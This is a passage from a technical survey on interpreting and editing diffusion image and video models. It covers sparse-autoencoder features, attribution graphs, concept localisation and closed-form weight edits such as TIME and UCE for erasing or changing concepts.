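This makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, and it also affects interventions. Suppose switching on a feature adds $\delta$ to a prediction. If it does so in both runs, the difference between them stays the same and the result changes by only $\delta$. If it does so only in the run with the prompt, the result changes by $(1+\omega)\delta$, or $8.5\delta$ when $\omega$ is 7.5.

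### Why dissection does not carry over directly

Dissection compares a unit's featuremap with the objects in the finished picture. In a 50-step diffusion model, each unit has 50 featuremaps per picture, and the first is computed from pure noise. A GAN's units are also active before the picture exists, but only a few layers separate them from the pixels. A change at the first diffusion step passes through 49 more runs of the whole network, and those runs may restore what the experimenter removed.

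A unit's role can also change from one denoising step to another. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) searched for inputs that activated one channel of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as strongly as possible, at up to three steps where the channel was most often active. One channel gave butterfly shapes when almost no noise was left and meaningless patterns at two noisier steps. Another gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and the pictures that normally activated it showed dogs, cats and bears. A single label would describe either channel badly, though the researchers judged the results by eye.

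### Locating a concept by comparing two prompts

The closest successor to unit dissection is a study of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. It borrows its design from brain imaging, which compares activity during a task with activity at rest. What they call a "Unit Neuron" is much larger than a GAN unit. It is a whole linear module, meaning a complete weight matrix with all its output channels, and the model has 264 of them. They select modules as follows:

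1. Generate pictures from 60 random seeds with a prompt such as "parachute", and again with empty text.
2. At each step, measure how widely activity is spread across the numbers in a module's output, and subtract the same measure for its input.
3. Average the results over the seeds, which gives each module one curve over time for the prompt and one for empty text.
4. Select the module if the rank correlation between its two curves is not statistically significant.

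For parachutes, this test selected six modules containing about 1% of the model's parameters. The test compares only the shapes of the curves, so a module would not qualify if the prompt doubled its response at every step. A module with small, erratic responses to both prompts could qualify by accident. Unlike the IoU of a GAN unit, the test does not use information about where the object appears.

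Li and colleagues measured how much the selection depends on the seeds with Jaccard similarity, which is IoU applied to sets of modules instead of pixels. The modules selected using one seed had a similarity of 20% to those selected using all 60 seeds. The similarity was 75% with 30 seeds and 83% with 50. Some of this agreement arises because the smaller groups came from the same 60 seeds. Comparing the selections from two separate groups of 60 would be a fairer test.

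To test whether location matters, they retrained only the selected modules to remove each of six concepts. The concept was then missing from 96.8% of pictures, compared with 14.2% for the unaltered model. Retraining the same number of randomly chosen modules raised the figure to 67.1%, and retraining random sets with about as many parameters raised it to 74.5%. The selected modules are therefore better places to intervene, but random modules produce much of the same effect, as random attention heads did in language models.

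Different concepts also share modules. Among 40 concepts, the module sets for some pairs from unrelated categories had a similarity as high as 0.71, the same as two sets of six modules with five in common. Li and colleagues therefore advise against simply zeroing the selected modules. Zeroing them removed the concept from 87.5% of pictures, but a score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions fell from 25.8 to 21.5. Retraining the modules kept the score at 24.6.

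### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

*Superposition* is a leading explanation for units with several meanings. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works if most features are absent most of the time, because overlapping features then rarely interfere. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to pass 32 features through eight numbers, with each feature absent 95% of the time. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten.

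Suppose two units encode three concepts: cat as (0.87, 0.5), beach as (−0.87, 0.5) and car as (0, −1). Zeroing the first unit turns both cat and beach into (0, 0.5), so the later layers can no longer distinguish them. Zeroing the second unit erases the car and weakens the other two. Zeroing units therefore can't remove only the cat, but subtracting the direction (0.87, 0.5) wherever there is a cat can.

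A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without labels. It takes the activations $x$ at one location, computes a long list of feature values $z$, keeps the $k$ largest and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x-b))), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Each column $f_c$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction for feature $c$. In the Stable Diffusion work described below, $x$ has 1,280 numbers and $z$ has 5,120.

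Szokalski and Modrzejewski repeated their search with features from a sparse autoencoder and got much clearer pictures. One feature produced a human figure at two of the three steps where it was most active, but an almost plain image at the third. So even these features don't always have one meaning throughout the generation process.

The rebuilt activations also lose information. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) report in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* that autoencoders that kept 10 or 20 features explained only 51% to 63% of the variance in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Experimenters therefore usually leave $x$ in place and add or subtract multiples of $f_c$, which preserves the part of $x$ that the autoencoder doesn't explain.

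### Painting with features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, avoided the problem of many steps by training their autoencoders on SDXL Turbo's one-step mode. They used 1.5 million prompts and one autoencoder for each of four transformer blocks. Bau is one of the authors, and the interventions closely resemble those in GANs. The same autoencoder serves all 256 squares of a 16×16 grid, so each feature has a featuremap. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is what a block adds at location $(i,j)$, the edit is

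$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + A_{ij} f_c$$

The user paints the strengths $A_{ij}$, using positive values to switch the feature on and negative values to switch it off. GANPaint set 20 units at the painted squares, whereas this brush adds one learned direction. The same features also worked in the four-step mode and in the full SDXL model without further training.

Features in the four blocks have different effects. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue, switching off features in one block removed tents and people from the background. Features in another block changed light, fur and colour. Those in a third block added local details such as buttons, but Surkov and colleagues think these features often need suitable features in other blocks to work. Door units in the church generator similarly needed a wall to produce a door. Features in the fourth block had only subtle effects.

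A quantitative test used pairs of pictures generated from the same noise and two nearly identical prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes". A segmentation model marked the animals. The program ranked features by how much more active they were on the pig than on the bunny, then added the top features to the bunny picture and subtracted the bunny's own features. A good edit brings the picture closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, without changing the rest of the picture much, as measured by LPIPS.

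Across nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples each, sparse features gave a better balance than individual neurons for everything except deleting objects, where the object often moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing. Except on deletion, sparse features also beat a simpler method that copies the whole difference in activations. That method was highly effective too, so the advantage of sparse features is finer control more than a stronger effect.

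### What can still change at each step

Tinaz and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, run for 50 steps, and trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of denoising. They labelled features much as in dissection, but required an IoU above 0.5. Using these labels, they could already predict object outlines from the middle block's features at the first step, with an average IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's estimate of the final picture showed nothing recognisable at that point.

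To find out whether the layout could still change, the researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They tested ten objects in all four quarters, adding each object's feature directions inside the chosen quarter and subtracting them elsewhere. A segmentation model then located the object's centre. In a second experiment, they added a direction for a cartoon look, a painting or a beach scene across the whole picture. They counted this edit as a success if the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept rose at all.

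| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter | Strength of the object edit | Style edit successful | Change caused by the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 4,000 | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 400 | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 1,000 | 78% | 0.11 |

Early edits controlled the layout and final edits did not, judged against the 25% of objects that would land in the chosen quarter by chance. In the middle stage, an attempt to place a book in one corner turned a teacup there into a book and left the original, larger book where it was. The positions were fixed by then, but part of the content could still change.

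The comparison between the early and middle edits is less reliable because the middle edit was only a tenth as strong. A stronger middle edit might have moved more objects, although the one used already distorted the pictures. The style percentages also need careful interpretation, because a random change would raise the similarity about half the time. The average similarity rose by 0.021 in the middle stage and by no more than 0.007 in the other two, which is better evidence that style is easiest to change in the middle.

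Early edits had to be very strong, probably because information could bypass them through the U-Net's skip connections, which go around the middle block, and through the run with empty text, which was not edited.

### Tracing features through a diffusion transformer

A feature map shows where a feature is active, but not what activated it or what it activates. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces these connections in FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that makes a picture in four steps. The model's early blocks keep text and image activations in separate streams that exchange information only through attention.

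The method uses *transcoders*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from themselves, while a transcoder predicts the output of one of the network's sublayers from its input, using sparse features. It therefore replaces a computation that is hard to follow with one whose parts can be followed. For a given prompt and step, Mazur and colleagues also hold fixed the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation. Everything between one feature and a later one is then linear, so they can calculate each earlier feature's contribution to a target feature. Leaving out a scaling factor, this is

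$$A_{i\to *} = z_i\,(g^{T} f_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation, $f_i$ is the direction it adds, and $g$ is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the activations at that point. If a feature has the activation 2 and each unit of it raises the target's input by 0.3, it contributes 0.6. A negative contribution holds the target down. Repeating the calculation for the most important earlier features produces a graph, which takes about 40 minutes.

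Over 20 target features, the text stream's share of these contributions fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" confirmed the trend. It removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two. This agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' results, although the model and the kind of edit differ.

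The graphs also helped find features that a search by activation would miss. Mazur and colleagues compared five features active on the words "baseball bat" with five that fed into them but were active on words such as "glove" and "batter". They suppressed each group in 48 pictures, and annotators labelled the results without knowing which edit they saw. Suppressing the "baseball bat" features replaced or removed the bat in 45.8% of pictures, compared with 6.3% for the features that fed into them. Suppressing the features that fed into them kept the bat's shape but lost its identity in 87.5% of pictures, usually leaving a plain wooden stick, compared with 27.1% for the "baseball bat" features.

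Another graph contained a feature that was active on the word "dog" and inhibited cat features. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. Inverting the cat-inhibiting feature alone never produced a cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The combined edit used weaker settings than the single edits, so the comparison isn't clean, but weaker settings would not obviously favour the combined edit.

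These edits changed more features than single-feature steering does, which could explain some of their success. Mazur and colleagues therefore ran a comparison with a fixed budget of four features. The task was to draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which the model tends to make red. Each edit suppressed the feature for red and three companions. Only the rule for choosing the companions varied, over eight prompts with 30 seeds each:

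| Companions of the red feature | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit at all | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

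Steering with the graph's features clearly beat steering with the red feature alone. It also destroyed fewer objects than steering with the features often active alongside the red one, but its lead over them on colour was not statistically significant. Nearly all the damage from the graph's features came from one prompt, a blue strawberry, where they destroyed the object in all 30 pictures. Across the other seven prompts, they destroyed only about three objects in 210 pictures. Redness may be part of how the model makes a strawberry recognisable.

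The graphs are far from complete. For targets in the image stream, the features in a graph account for only 46% of what drives the target, and error terms account for another 30%. The graphs cover 16 of the model's 57 blocks. They also treat attention as given, so they don't show why a location attends to a particular word. The interventions are stronger evidence than the graphs, because the full model produced the final pictures.

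### Whether a feature's score predicts its effect

Most methods choose features by their activations and then use them to change a network, which assumes that a feature that matches a concept also controls it. Three audits from 2026 tested this assumption, though none of them examined an image generator.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied language models. One model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that scored highest for this task barely changed the probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this altered the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example to illustrate the mismatch between score and effect, but the pattern held more widely. For features whose removal had any effect, the gradient correctly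 predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear fit to the activations did so in only 17% to 35%, partly because a fit that reads only the last word predicts no effect for features active elsewhere.

They also proved that better statistics alone can't generally close the gap. Ordinary inputs show how a network behaves only along the directions in which its activations normally vary, so two networks can agree on all those inputs and still respond differently when an edit pushes the activations in a new direction. The same concern applies to setting a GAN unit to zero if zero is outside its usual range.

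Bal found a more specific failure in small networks whose true features were known. The autoencoder's directions closely matched 22 true features, but two of the matching autoencoder features never became active when they should have, so switching them off did nothing. In a badly trained autoencoder, this happened for 17 of the 22. It also happened for one of seven well-matched features in GPT-2 small, a real language model.

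Superposition can cause this even when training is good. If a network represents two concepts as opposite directions, an autoencoder feature with only positive values may be active for one and inactive for the other. Adding or subtracting the feature's direction can still control both concepts. A test that only switches features off would therefore miss a direction that works well for switching a concept on.

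Features may also depend on the autoencoder as much as on the network. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same layer of an image-recognition model, changing only the random seed, then paired features with similar directions and removed each one separately. Depending on the model and layer, the effects of the two removals differed by at most half the size of the first effect in only 12% to 70% of pairs. With randomly shuffled pairs, the figure was zero. Many features are therefore reproducible, but an experimenter who finds a "cat feature" in one autoencoder cannot assume that another would contain its equivalent.

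The gap between activation and effect is similar to the gap between IoU and causal effect in GANs, where zeroing the units with the highest IoU still removed about half of the tree pixels. Zeroing a set of units can work even if several of them have no effect, whereas the language-model audit mostly tested features one at a time. The colour experiment in FLUX also used sets, and choosing features by activation alone worked nearly as well as choosing them with the graph.

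Surkov and colleagues also ranked their features by activation, which may be why deleting objects went badly. This would be easy to check in SDXL Turbo's one-step mode, where a single backward pass can estimate how much each feature contributes to the area that a segmentation network labels as the object. An experimenter could repeat the 43 deletions with features ranked by that estimate. If the objects still reappeared elsewhere, the ranking would be an unlikely cause, and the model probably has other ways to draw the object in the prompt.

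## Editing a diffusion model's assumptions through its weights

Stable Diffusion draws red roses when given the prompt "a field of roses", which doesn't mention a colour. A user can ask for blue roses or steer the model's features, but has to do so for every new picture. In *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) instead changed the model's weights once. Afterwards the model drew blue roses for "a field of roses" and for other prompts, such as "a vase of roses", while poppies stayed red. Their method, TIME, resembles the rank-one update for GANs, but it edits the layers where the prompt enters the network.

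### Where words meet the picture

Write $c_i$ for the text encoder's vector for word $i$ of the prompt. In every cross-attention layer, one matrix turns this vector into a key, $W_Kc_i$, and another turns it into a value, $W_Vc_i$. Each location in the picture has a query $q$, which the layer compares with the keys to set the weight $a_i$ of each word. The location then receives a weighted average of the values:

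$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q^TW_Kc_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q^TW_Kc_j/\sqrt{m})}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i\,W_Vc_i$$

Here $m$ is the length of a key. "Key" and "value" have different meanings here than in the GAN section, which treats a matrix as a memory. In that view, $c_i$ is the key for both matrices, and each matrix's output for $c_i$ is the stored value.

These two matrices take only text as input. The vector for "roses" is the same at all 50 denoising steps, so a single change to the matrices affects the word in the same way at every step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

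The user supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for "roses" in the destination prompt, $c_i^*$, carries some information about "blue". TIME discards the vector for "blue" and changes each matrix so that it maps $c_i$, the vector for "roses" in the source prompt, to the output it used to give for $c_i^*$. Editing all 16 layers takes about 0.4 seconds.

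### Deriving the edit

Write $W$ for either matrix before the edit, $W'$ for the same matrix afterwards, and $v_i^* = Wc_i^*$ for the wanted output. TIME minimises

$$\sum_i \|W'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\|W'-W\|_F^2$$

The last term adds up the squared changes in all the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W'$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (W'c_i - v_i^*)c_i^T + \lambda(W'-W) = 0$$

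Moving the terms with $W'$ to one side gives

$$W'\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^T\Big) = \lambda W + \sum_i v_i^*c_i^T$$

and therefore

$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^*c_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists when $\lambda$ is positive, because $\sum_i c_ic_i^T$ has no negative eigenvalues and $\lambda I$ raises each of them by $\lambda$.

The relation to the GAN update is easiest to see with a single edited vector $c$. The left-hand formula below is TIME's change to the weights, and the right-hand one is the GAN update, written with the same letters:

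$$\frac{(v^*-Wc)\,c^T}{\lambda + c^Tc} \qquad\qquad \frac{(v^*-Wc)\,(C^{-1}c)^T}{c^TC^{-1}c}$$

The two updates are the same if $C$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The GAN update uses a measured $C$, the statistics of the keys that a layer normally receives. TIME uses $\lambda I$ instead, which in effect assumes that text vectors vary equally in every direction. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, interpret $\lambda I$ as a stand-in for the covariance of all the concepts in the model's vocabulary. The GAN formula also requires an exact match to the wanted output, while TIME only approximates it.

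This assumption affects other words. TIME changes the output for another vector $x$ by $(v^*-Wc)$ times $c^Tx/(\lambda+c^Tc)$, so the spillover depends on how much $x$ overlaps with $c$. Take an invented matrix that outputs only blueness and starts at zero. The vectors are (2, 1) for roses, (2, −1) for poppies and (2, 0) for tulips, and the user wants roses to have a blueness of 5:

| | New weights | Roses | Poppies | Tulips |
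|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, $\lambda$ close to 0 | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| TIME, $\lambda = 5$ | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| GAN formula, $C$ measured on roses and poppies | (1.25, 2.5) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Raising $\lambda$ makes the poppies less blue, but it makes the roses less blue in the same proportion. The first number, as measured, is large for both flowers, so the GAN formula relies more on the second, which distinguishes them.

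### Green puppies and green cats

To test TIME, Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 pairs of source and destination prompts, such as "a dog" and "a green dog". Each pair came with five related prompts that the edit should affect ("a puppy") and five neighbouring ones that it should not ("a cat"). They kept the 104 pairs for which the unedited model could already draw the destination prompt reliably. They generated 24 pictures per prompt and used CLIP to classify each picture as fitting either the plain description or the one with the new attribute.

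| Pictures with the new attribute | Unedited model | After the edit | Unedited model, attribute in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt used for the edit | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Related prompts | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Neighbouring prompts | 9.9% | 31.7% | |

The edit therefore carried over to most pictures for related prompts, but it also affected some pictures of neighbouring objects. Some of the 31.7% is CLIP's error or chance, since the unedited model scored 9.9%, so the edit accounts for about 22 percentage points. Orgad and colleagues deliberately chose close neighbours, such as foxes and wolves for an edit to dogs. On 30,000 ordinary captions, FID was 12.67 before editing and 12.10 after, so general quality did not fall. However, they divided these captions among the 104 edited models, and few captions can have involved the edited object.

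In a trial on eight other pairs, $\lambda$ did little to control the spillover. Raising it from 0.1 to 10,000 lowered the success rate on related prompts from 67.8% to 49.3%, but increased the share of neighbouring pictures that stayed unchanged only from 65.4% to 66.5%. Eight pairs is a small sample, but the result matches what the formula predicts if puppies and cats overlap with dogs to a similar degree.

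TIME changes what the model draws by default, but an explicit word in the prompt usually still overrides that default. When Orgad and colleagues edited the model to draw more men in some professions, the prompt "a female [profession]" still produced female figures in 99.7% of pictures. The method also cannot add a visual idea that the model lacks. Its success on a pair correlated at 0.73 with the unedited model's ability to draw the destination when prompted for it.

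Making many edits together worsened the spillover. With 82 edits in one model, the success rate was 89% on the edited prompts and 75% on related ones, but only 47% of the neighbouring pictures stayed as they should.

### A list of concepts to preserve

Gandikota and colleagues, who include Orgad and Bau, replaced the general penalty with an explicit list. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, and minimises

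$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|W'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\|W'c_j - Wc_j\|^2$$

The same steps as before give

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^T + W\sum_{P} c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The sum over $P$ replaces $\lambda I$. If the preserved vectors are the coordinate axes, each scaled to length $\sqrt\lambda$, this sum equals $\lambda I$ and UCE becomes TIME. With real concepts in $P$, the sum contains statistics of the inputs, as $C$ did for GANs, but they come from a hand-written list rather than a large sample. In the flower example, preserving poppies gives exactly the weights in the last row of the table, but tulips, which are not on the list, still turn partly blue.

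To remove an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues mapped the artist's name to "art". They started with 1,000 artists, removed some and preserved the rest, then tested the model on ordinary captions. A higher CLIP score means the pictures fit their captions better, and LPIPS measures how much the pictures differ from the unedited model's.

| Artists removed | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
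| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 | |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

Removing up to 100 artists did little damage, but removing 500 ruined the model. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. Other explanations are possible, because removing more artists also meant preserving fewer, with none preserved in the last row. Capacity may matter too, because text vectors in early versions of Stable Diffusion have 768 numbers, and a matrix that has to return the same output for 1,000 names has little freedom left in how it handles other words. Removing 500 artists while preserving a fixed list of ordinary objects would help to separate these explanations.

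UCE removed each of ten object classes in turn, such as churches and parachutes, without explicitly preserving any other concepts. An image classifier recognised the removed object in 2.6% of the pictures that should have shown it, down from 78.2% before the edit. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8%, compared with 78.2% before. Fine-tuning left the removed object in 12.6% of pictures and lowered accuracy on the other classes to 63.2%. When UCE removed all ten classes together, the classifier recognised the removed objects in only 4.0% of pictures. A model may still produce a concept after an edit meant to remove it.

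Gandikota and colleagues also tried to balance the share of men and women in pictures of 35 professions. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (a single gender), the average imbalance was 0.67 in the unedited model, 0.44 with TIME, 0.31 with TIME plus preserved concepts, and 0.22 with UCE. Preserving concepts therefore accounts for over half of UCE's improvement over TIME. The rest came from editing in rounds and adding each profession to the preserved list once its pictures were balanced.

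Later methods can edit more concepts. In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), up to 300 edits had only a minor effect on other concepts, while the performance of earlier methods declined quickly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the 2024 method first uses the model's own output as a training signal and then applies a closed-form update. MACE combines a closed-form edit with small trained additions to the network.

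### Where attributes are stored

TIME and UCE edit every cross-attention layer without first locating the model's information about roses or Van Gogh. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the tracing method used on language models to look for where this information is stored. They scrambled the vector for "Van Gogh" with noise, restored one layer at a time, and used CLIP to measure whether the picture fitted the original caption again.

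Many of the U-Net's 70 layers could restore an attribute, but which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer, which relates parts of the picture to one another, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. The only place in the text encoder that restored all four attributes was the first of its 12 self-attention layers, at the last word of the subject.

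Most cross-attention layers failed this test, although TIME and UCE make successful edits in these layers. The results are compatible because all 16 layers receive the same text vectors. Restoring one layer leaves the other 15 using the noisy vector, whereas TIME changes all 16.

Basu and colleagues then edited the layer they had found in the text encoder, using the same least-squares formula as TIME. The edit took under a second. After they changed the model's president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the pictures' CLIP similarity to the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit at any of the other 11 layers had no useful effect. Tracing therefore predicted where editing would work, unlike in the language-model study by Hase and colleagues, though a stronger edit might have succeeded at other layers too.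 The edited layer does not necessarily hold the visual knowledge, because it comes before the U-Net. Editing it for a name like Van Gogh changes only the input the U-Net receives for that name, and leaves the U-Net's weights for painting in his style unchanged.

The single location was also specific to some models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found none in the text encoders of two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, and switched to a more direct test. They gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute, such as "a painting" with no style named, and gave all the other layers the full prompt. If the style disappears from the image, those neighbouring layers control it.

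| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style controlled from | Objects controlled from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | layer 8 | layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| SD-XL | 70 | layer 45 | layer 15 |

Two to five layers in a row were enough in these models. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt, with layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the American president. Basu and colleagues suggest that the location depends more on a model's architecture than on its training data, because OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, has the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is weak evidence, since fine-tuning starts from the original weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 also have similar U-Nets but differ in where they control objects.

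Closed-form edits to only these few layers removed styles and objects in every model except DeepFloyd, and worked better than edits to all the layers. Basu and colleagues attribute the exception to the text encoder. In the CLIP encoders of the other models, each word can draw only on earlier words, and the last word of the subject holds most of the information about it. DeepFloyd's encoder, T5, lets words draw on each other in both directions, so later words also carry essential information, which an edit that remaps only the subject's last word misses.

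### Image transformers

Some transformer-based generators no longer have a separate place where text enters. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) explains that information in a U-Net flows one way, from text to picture, whereas Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 put the text and image vectors into one joint attention operation, in which each can influence the other.

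Joint attention removes both conditions that made TIME simple. The vector for "roses" now changes from block to block and depends on the unfinished picture, so there is no single $c_i$ to put into the formula. *FreeFlux* (2025) points out that some blocks in FLUX have separate matrices for text and image, while others use the same matrices for both. Changing the shared matrices to make the word "rose" mean a blue rose would also change how the block processes every part of the picture.

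Not all transformers work this way. PixArt-α, for example, has 28 blocks and keeps ordinary cross-attention. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied it together with FLUX and SANA, another image transformer. For each block, they measured how much the word $j$ adds to the image location $i$ over all attention heads $h$:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_h a^h_{i,j}\,v^h_j\,W^h_o\Big\|$$

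Here $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $v^h_j$ the word's value and $W^h_o$ the head's output matrix. A word with a high weight but a tiny value therefore gets a low score. They averaged the scores over locations, prompts and random seeds, chose the blocks with the highest averages, and gave those blocks a prompt without the concept.

In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four blocks removed the styles of about 80% of artists. Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about twelve. In SANA, knowledge was concentrated in a narrow group of blocks. In FLUX, famous characters, places and people depended on fewer blocks than animals did. Using the score to choose six blocks lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.778, slightly less than the drop to 0.767 found by trying every run of six neighbouring blocks.

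Zarei and colleagues used the locations to guide fine-tuning rather than a closed-form edit. Fine-tuning only five blocks of PixArt-α removed artists' styles about as well as fine-tuning all 28, and damaged other styles less.

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced gender and racial stereotypes in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They ran two prompts from the same noise, copied one layer's output from the second run into the first, and measured how closely the first picture then resembled the second. A few layers had most of the influence. Early ones set the picture's structure, middle ones took the stereotyped concept from the text, and late ones spread it across the picture. To reduce the bias, Chen and colleagues added learned directions to the image activations at these layers. They left the weights unchanged, partly because editing them would require a separate copy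 of the model for each fairness target.

### Video transformers

The clearest recent test of closed-form editing is on text-to-video models. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses UCE's formula to edit the key and value matrices of Wan2.1, a video transformer that still has cross-attention, to remove 16 concepts together: ten classes of object, five painters and nudity. It adapts the formula to video by averaging each concept's vector with those of four phrases that describe it in motion, such as "parachute drifting", and by weakening the edit in the late denoising steps, which refine texture.

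The edit took about a minute but left the concepts largely visible. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small add-on for each concept, with a strength that varies by video frame and denoising step. With the add-ons, a classifier recognised the removed objects in 4.9% of cases, down from 77.8% in the unedited model. The rate for the best competing method was 15.5%. When UCE removed nearly the same objects from Stable Diffusion with the closed-form edit alone, the rate was 4.0%.

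The text encoder is a likely cause of Wan2.1's weaker result, though the model differs from Stable Diffusion in other ways too. Wan2.1 has a T5 encoder, and Li and colleagues' edit uses only the vector of the concept's last word. The same combination failed in DeepFloyd. Researchers could test this explanation by remapping every word of the prompt, as TIME does, or by applying the last-word edit to PixArt-α, which also has a T5 encoder but makes still images.

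The best layer to edit varies within T5 as well. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) removed concepts from the related model Wan2.2 by subtracting sparse features from the activations of one text-encoder layer. The best layer differed by concept, so their method learns which layer separates a concept most clearly from related ones. It reduced the share of frames showing a French horn from 70.4% to 7.8%, compared with 26.8% for the best earlier method.

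Closed-form editing still helped in Wan2.1 as a first step. Add-ons trained on the edited model removed more of the concepts and reduced video quality less than add-ons trained on the original model.
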